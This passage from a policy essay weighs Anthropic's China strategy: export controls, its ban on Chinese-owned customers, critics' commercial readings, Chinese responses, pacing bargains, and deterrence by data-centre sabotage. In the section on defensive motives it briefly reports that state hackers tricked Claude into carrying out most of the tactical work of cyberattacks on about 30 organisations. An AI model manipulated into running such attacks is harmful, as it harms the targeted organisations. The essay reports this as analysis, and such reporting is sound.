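Anthropic explains how denying rivals chips would slow them much better than it explains how a lead would persuade them. It can trace how chips allow more experiments, which produce better models, and estimate the delay in months. It has no comparable account of how a 12–24 month lead would persuade Beijing to change its trade policy. China might give way, but it might also wait until it had caught up, or retaliate by withholding the rare earth metals and magnets that Western manufacturers need. Chhabra himself warned the Senate that China uses its control of such exports to put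 pressure on the US.

The plan for using the lead is the weakest part. Amodei's pacing essays contain one definite proposal, using some of the lead for safety, which changes what American companies do. Neither he nor Anthropic has said what concessions the US should ask China for, in what order, or what it should offer in return.

The most important gap is the lack of a specific offer to China. In November 2026 Amodei wanted an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping export controls in place. If the controls are not negotiable, they can weaken China's position before a negotiation, but the US would have to offer something else in return for an agreement, such as medicines developed with AI, a promise not to use its military advantage, or equal limits on its own companies. Amodei has mentioned the general benefits of AI and coordinated pacing, but he has not turned either into an offer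 that a government could accept or reject.

Rhodium Group treats the choice between a transactional approach and robust enforcement as the central question for American technology controls. Anthropic firmly favors enforcement. Its statements call for a lead, mostly explain the effects of that lead, and offer a partial plan. They describe a serious strategy of denial but only outline a bargain.

### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

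Anthropic has also denied access to its own products. It already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) closed that gap by barring any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region, regardless of where the customer operated.

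Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force China-controlled companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also feared that they would distill its models and "compete globally" with American and allied technology companies. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the ban as the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company and reported that it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

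In his February 2026 statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had chosen to forgo "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is the best public figure for the cost, but it is self-reported, and Amodei did not say what period it covers or how Anthropic calculated it. Two days before the ban, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Anthropic was raising $13 billion from investors. A loss of $300–500 million would equal about 2–4% of that. The sacrifice was large enough to show some commitment, but Anthropic could easily afford it.

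Anthropic may also have recovered part of the cost. A customer that uses Claude's answers to train a competing model can cost Anthropic more in lost sales than it pays in fees. Chhabra acknowledged a related aim when he told the Senate that American AI should not help Chinese platforms gain global market share.

A company can regain access if its Chinese owners sell enough of their shares, but the Chinese government can't get the ban lifted by, say, signing a safety agreement or limiting its army's use of AI. The ban therefore denies Chinese-owned companies access to Claude rather than offering Beijing a bargain, and it hasn't fully worked. Five months after announcing it, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using Claude through fraudulent accounts.

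### Power, defence or profit?

People who accept all these facts still disagree about what they mean. Some see a strategy to shape rivals, others an effort to stop China from dominating the world militarily, and others a company protecting its business.

The best evidence for a strategy to shape rivals is *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei openly describes isolating adversaries until they accept a bargain. The 2028 paper adds trade to the subjects on which the US would have leverage, and a country doesn't need leverage over trade to protect itself from attack. Amodei's February statement also went beyond defence. He wrote of using AI "to defeat our autocratic adversaries", and said that American military and intelligence agencies were already using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic is therefore helping to build the military advantage that he called "the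 stick" in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

The clearest evidence for a defensive aim is footnote 10 of the DeepSeek essay, in which Amodei limited the goal to preventing military dominance. In a statement for the Paris AI summit a few weeks later, Anthropic again said that authoritarian countries must not use AI "to establish global military dominance". The company also had direct experience of the threat. According to Chhabra, it discovered in September 2025 that hackers working for the Chinese state had tricked Claude into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for the main decisions.

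But a defensive motive doesn't rule out a strategy to shape rivals. A country that fears an attack may try to limit its rival's weapons, win over its rival's friends and negotiate from strength. Footnote 10 gives Amodei's reason for wanting a lead, and the coalition proposals show how he hoped to use it. The defensive reading is strained only where the goals go beyond what safety requires, as the 2028 paper's goals for the world market do.

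Even if the motive for a policy is defensive, Beijing may not see it that way. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and lead it to arm. The criticism is reasonable, because Amodei recognises that his coalition would achieve military superiority but doesn't explain how China could tell whether the coalition intended to use that superiority only for defence.

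### The case that it is about money

Chinese commentators mostly favour the commercial explanation. After the first pacing essay, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, interviewed several of them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that cheap, openly available Chinese models were challenging Anthropic's business and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, argued that if the public believes AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company stops looking like an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". He said this increases the company's political importance and its valuation.

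Yao Xu and Guo Borui set out the argument in more detail in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They argued that the mandatory safety tests Amodei proposed in June would cost Anthropic little, because it already runs many of them, but would burden smaller companies, universities and open-source developers. They also said his warnings would help Anthropic present itself as a responsible company before going public. They read his proposed coalition partly as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration.

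The political part of their argument is less convincing. Yao and Guo pointed out that Amodei wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the US, which they took as a concession to the administration's "America First" policy. But four months earlier he had refused to let the Department of War use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons anywhere. He thought the technology was not reliable enough for such weapons. The department threatened to remove Claude from its systems and label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". If Anthropic had mainly wanted to please the government, it would probably have given in.

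Yao and Guo also recognised that Anthropic's politics can hurt its business. They cited the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's own models, and concluded that a company that ties itself to national strategy can become a target of the same powers it wanted the state to use.

The American critic Dave Karpf reached a similar view of Amodei's motives from a different starting point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepted that Amodei believes what he writes, but argued that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". As evidence, he cited Amodei's failure to delay Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. He also argued that every proposal in Amodei's three-step pacing plan benefits Anthropic, and expected the company to revise the proposals if they got in its way.

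Anthropic's main reply is that its policies have cost it money. Chhabra told the Senate that the company had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest" when it imposed the customer ban, and Amodei cited the lost revenue to make the same point. In June, Amodei answered the charge that his warnings are marketing by saying that the public worries about AI because its risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), he had presented honesty about both risks and benefits as part of the company's founding principle.

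The word "near-term" doesn't rule out the critics' explanation, because a company can give up revenue this year to weaken competitors that would cost it more later. The timing of Amodei's proposals is better evidence against the critics. In October 2024, before DeepSeek's V3 and R1 made Chinese companies look like serious competitors to Anthropic, he had already called for a coalition that withheld chips. Commercial interest can hardly have been the source of the idea, although it may help explain why the company has since put so much effort into it, and why distillation and global market share have become so prominent in its case.

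### How China has responded

Chinese officials have so far treated Amodei's proposals as an attempt at containment. When he called for slower development in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry described his warnings as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Days earlier, the Ministry of Commerce had said that American accusations of large-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law.

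Chinese experts also questioned the sincerity of the American debate about slowing down. Some argued in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that both sides wanted to contain China and preserve American technological dominance. This is partly true. Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and his opponents in Washington don't want to slow down because they fear losing that lead.

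Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold back its progress. Rivals can cooperate while competing hard, as the US and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms agreements. But Amodei has given Beijing little reason to believe that cooperation would improve its position, and he has not described what China could do to have the restrictions removed.

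Leicht and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, did not expect China's position to be permanent. Singer thought it reflected the state of US-China relations and might change as Chinese companies found evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. If he is right, experience with dangerous models could do more than American pressure to bring China to an agreement. A long American lead might even delay that experience, because Chinese companies would develop such models later.

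The two governments had meanwhile been preparing to talk. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, described plans for a dialogue on AI before President Xi Jinping's visit to the US in late September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The dialogue was meant to follow up on the May summit between Trump and Xi, although according to one report the AI discussion would not take place. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' meeting.

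Bessent had already ruled out the most ambitious result, saying on 8 September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause." At almost the same time, Chinese officials were rejecting a slowdown as an American scheme. Each government could therefore point to the other as its reason to continue. A more modest measure, such as a hotline for AI incidents, avoids much of this problem. Whichever country is ahead, both benefit from early warning of an AI system that is out of control, and neither has to give up any of its position to provide it.

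### Would China accept second place?

If both countries agreed to slow down and develop AI at the same speed, the gap between them would stay the same, and China would have promised to remain behind. China might tolerate a fixed gap of five months, but a gap of two years, the upper end of Anthropic's target, would be much harder to accept. A longer lead therefore gives the US more to bargain with but makes a simple agreement to slow down less attractive to China.

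The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have made this problem central to their proposals. Their March 2025 reply to the DeepSeek essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), compares AI development to a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent starts at the beginning. If both start together, the sensible choice is to cancel the race, because each is as likely to lose as to win, and losing is far worse than not running.

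They recognised that a lead in AI might become more valuable as it grows. In their example, a country whose AI is 5% better gains about 5% more of world output, while one whose AI is 10% better gains 20%, so the second five points add about 15%. A country that is well ahead therefore has good reason to race harder. But when two countries are level, the next step gains either of them little, and its rival can cancel that gain by spending more too.

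This last step is open to doubt. If leads compound, the first small advantage is valuable mainly because it makes the next one easier to get, and the calculation leaves that out. Both countries would then have a strong reason to race even when level, particularly if each feared the other would get ahead first. The argument for cancelling the race is still sound if each can check that the other has stopped.

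Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint US–Chinese laboratory, with one chief executive from each country and equal shares of control and tax revenue. It would have to stay at the frontier so that both countries got the most powerful AI at the same time. They thought inspectors would need to watch only the best models elsewhere, which require large, conspicuous data centres. That was more plausible in early 2025 than it is now, because AI-accelerated research gives a secret project more ways to improve without a larger data centre.

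By October 2026, Salib and Goldstein still thought that China would reject any pacing deal that left it permanently in second place, but they now argued that the US should be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, to get a mutual deal. The US would give up throttling in return for pacing, as the subtitle of their article, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests.

Amodei would use many of the same tools, but he would keep up the pressure after an agreement. In Salib and Goldstein's plan, China can end or avoid the pressure by agreeing to slow down. Their plan is much closer to a real bargain, since a threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying removes the threat. But many of the controls are already in force, so to offer this bargain the US would have to relax some of them or credibly promise not to tighten them further. If the US relaxed controls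 and China then broke the deal, China would already have the additional chips.

### Would a closing window invite an attack?

Besides racing or bargaining, China could try to stop the US from getting too far ahead. Goldstein and Salib warned in 2025 that one country could start a war merely because it expects the other to leap ahead, on the theory that "a war now is better than a war later".

The best-known version of this warning is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one country seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and quiet tampering, move on to cyberattacks on data centres and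 their power supplies, and finally bomb them. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They hoped it would be stable, because a country that expected sabotage would not try for a monopoly.

The logic is simple to write down. Suppose that a country would lose D if its rival came to dominate it, that sabotage would reduce the chance of this by p, and that sabotage would cost it C, including any retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile if:

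p × D > C

If D is 100 and sabotage lowers the chance of domination by 10 percentage points, sabotage is worthwhile for China as long as it expects to lose less than 10 by doing it. These numbers are only an illustration, but the formula points to a problem for Anthropic's argument. A more decisive and lasting lead makes D larger, which gives China more reason to prevent it. If a lead lasts only a year or two, as the evidence so far suggests, China has much less reason to risk a war.

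Critics doubt that MAIM would work as reliably as nuclear deterrence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that governments can't observe each other's AI progress well enough. They can count data centres, but they might miss a better algorithm, or mistake ordinary progress for a breakthrough and attack without cause. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argued the same year that it is too unclear when rivals are supposed to act, and that this point may come too late. METR's study of Anthropic, from which Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, supports their concern.

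Sabotage also tends to delay a project rather than end it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the US and Israel are widely believed to have created, destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran went on to install many more. American AI companies keep chips at many sites, so an attacker would have to hit many of those sites or attack repeatedly, and each attack would increase the risk of war.

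China has an easier alternative, which is to steal the models. Copying would also let China benefit from American progress, and it would lose much of that benefit if it shut down the American laboratories. If better security stopped the copying, it would help preserve the American lead, but it would also make sabotage more attractive because China would gain less from leaving those laboratories alone.

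The American nuclear monopoly suggests that a rival doesn't always attack when it is running out of time to stop the leader. The Soviet Union spied, copied and built its own bomb. But it had no easy way to sabotage the American programme, whereas a country can now launch a cyberattack from the other side of the world and deny it.

How threatened China feels depends partly on what the US and its AI companies say. An "eternal 1991" sounds much like the bid for permanent dominance that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought would provoke sabotage. The 2028 scenario, in which China gets similar AI a year or two later, is less alarming, although Anthropic also wrote of locking in the lead. A believable offer to share the benefits of AI and leave China secure in second place would reduce D, and so reduce the reason to attack. The carrot in Amodei's original plan is therefore important to the plan's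 safety, but he and Anthropic have developed it less than the other parts.
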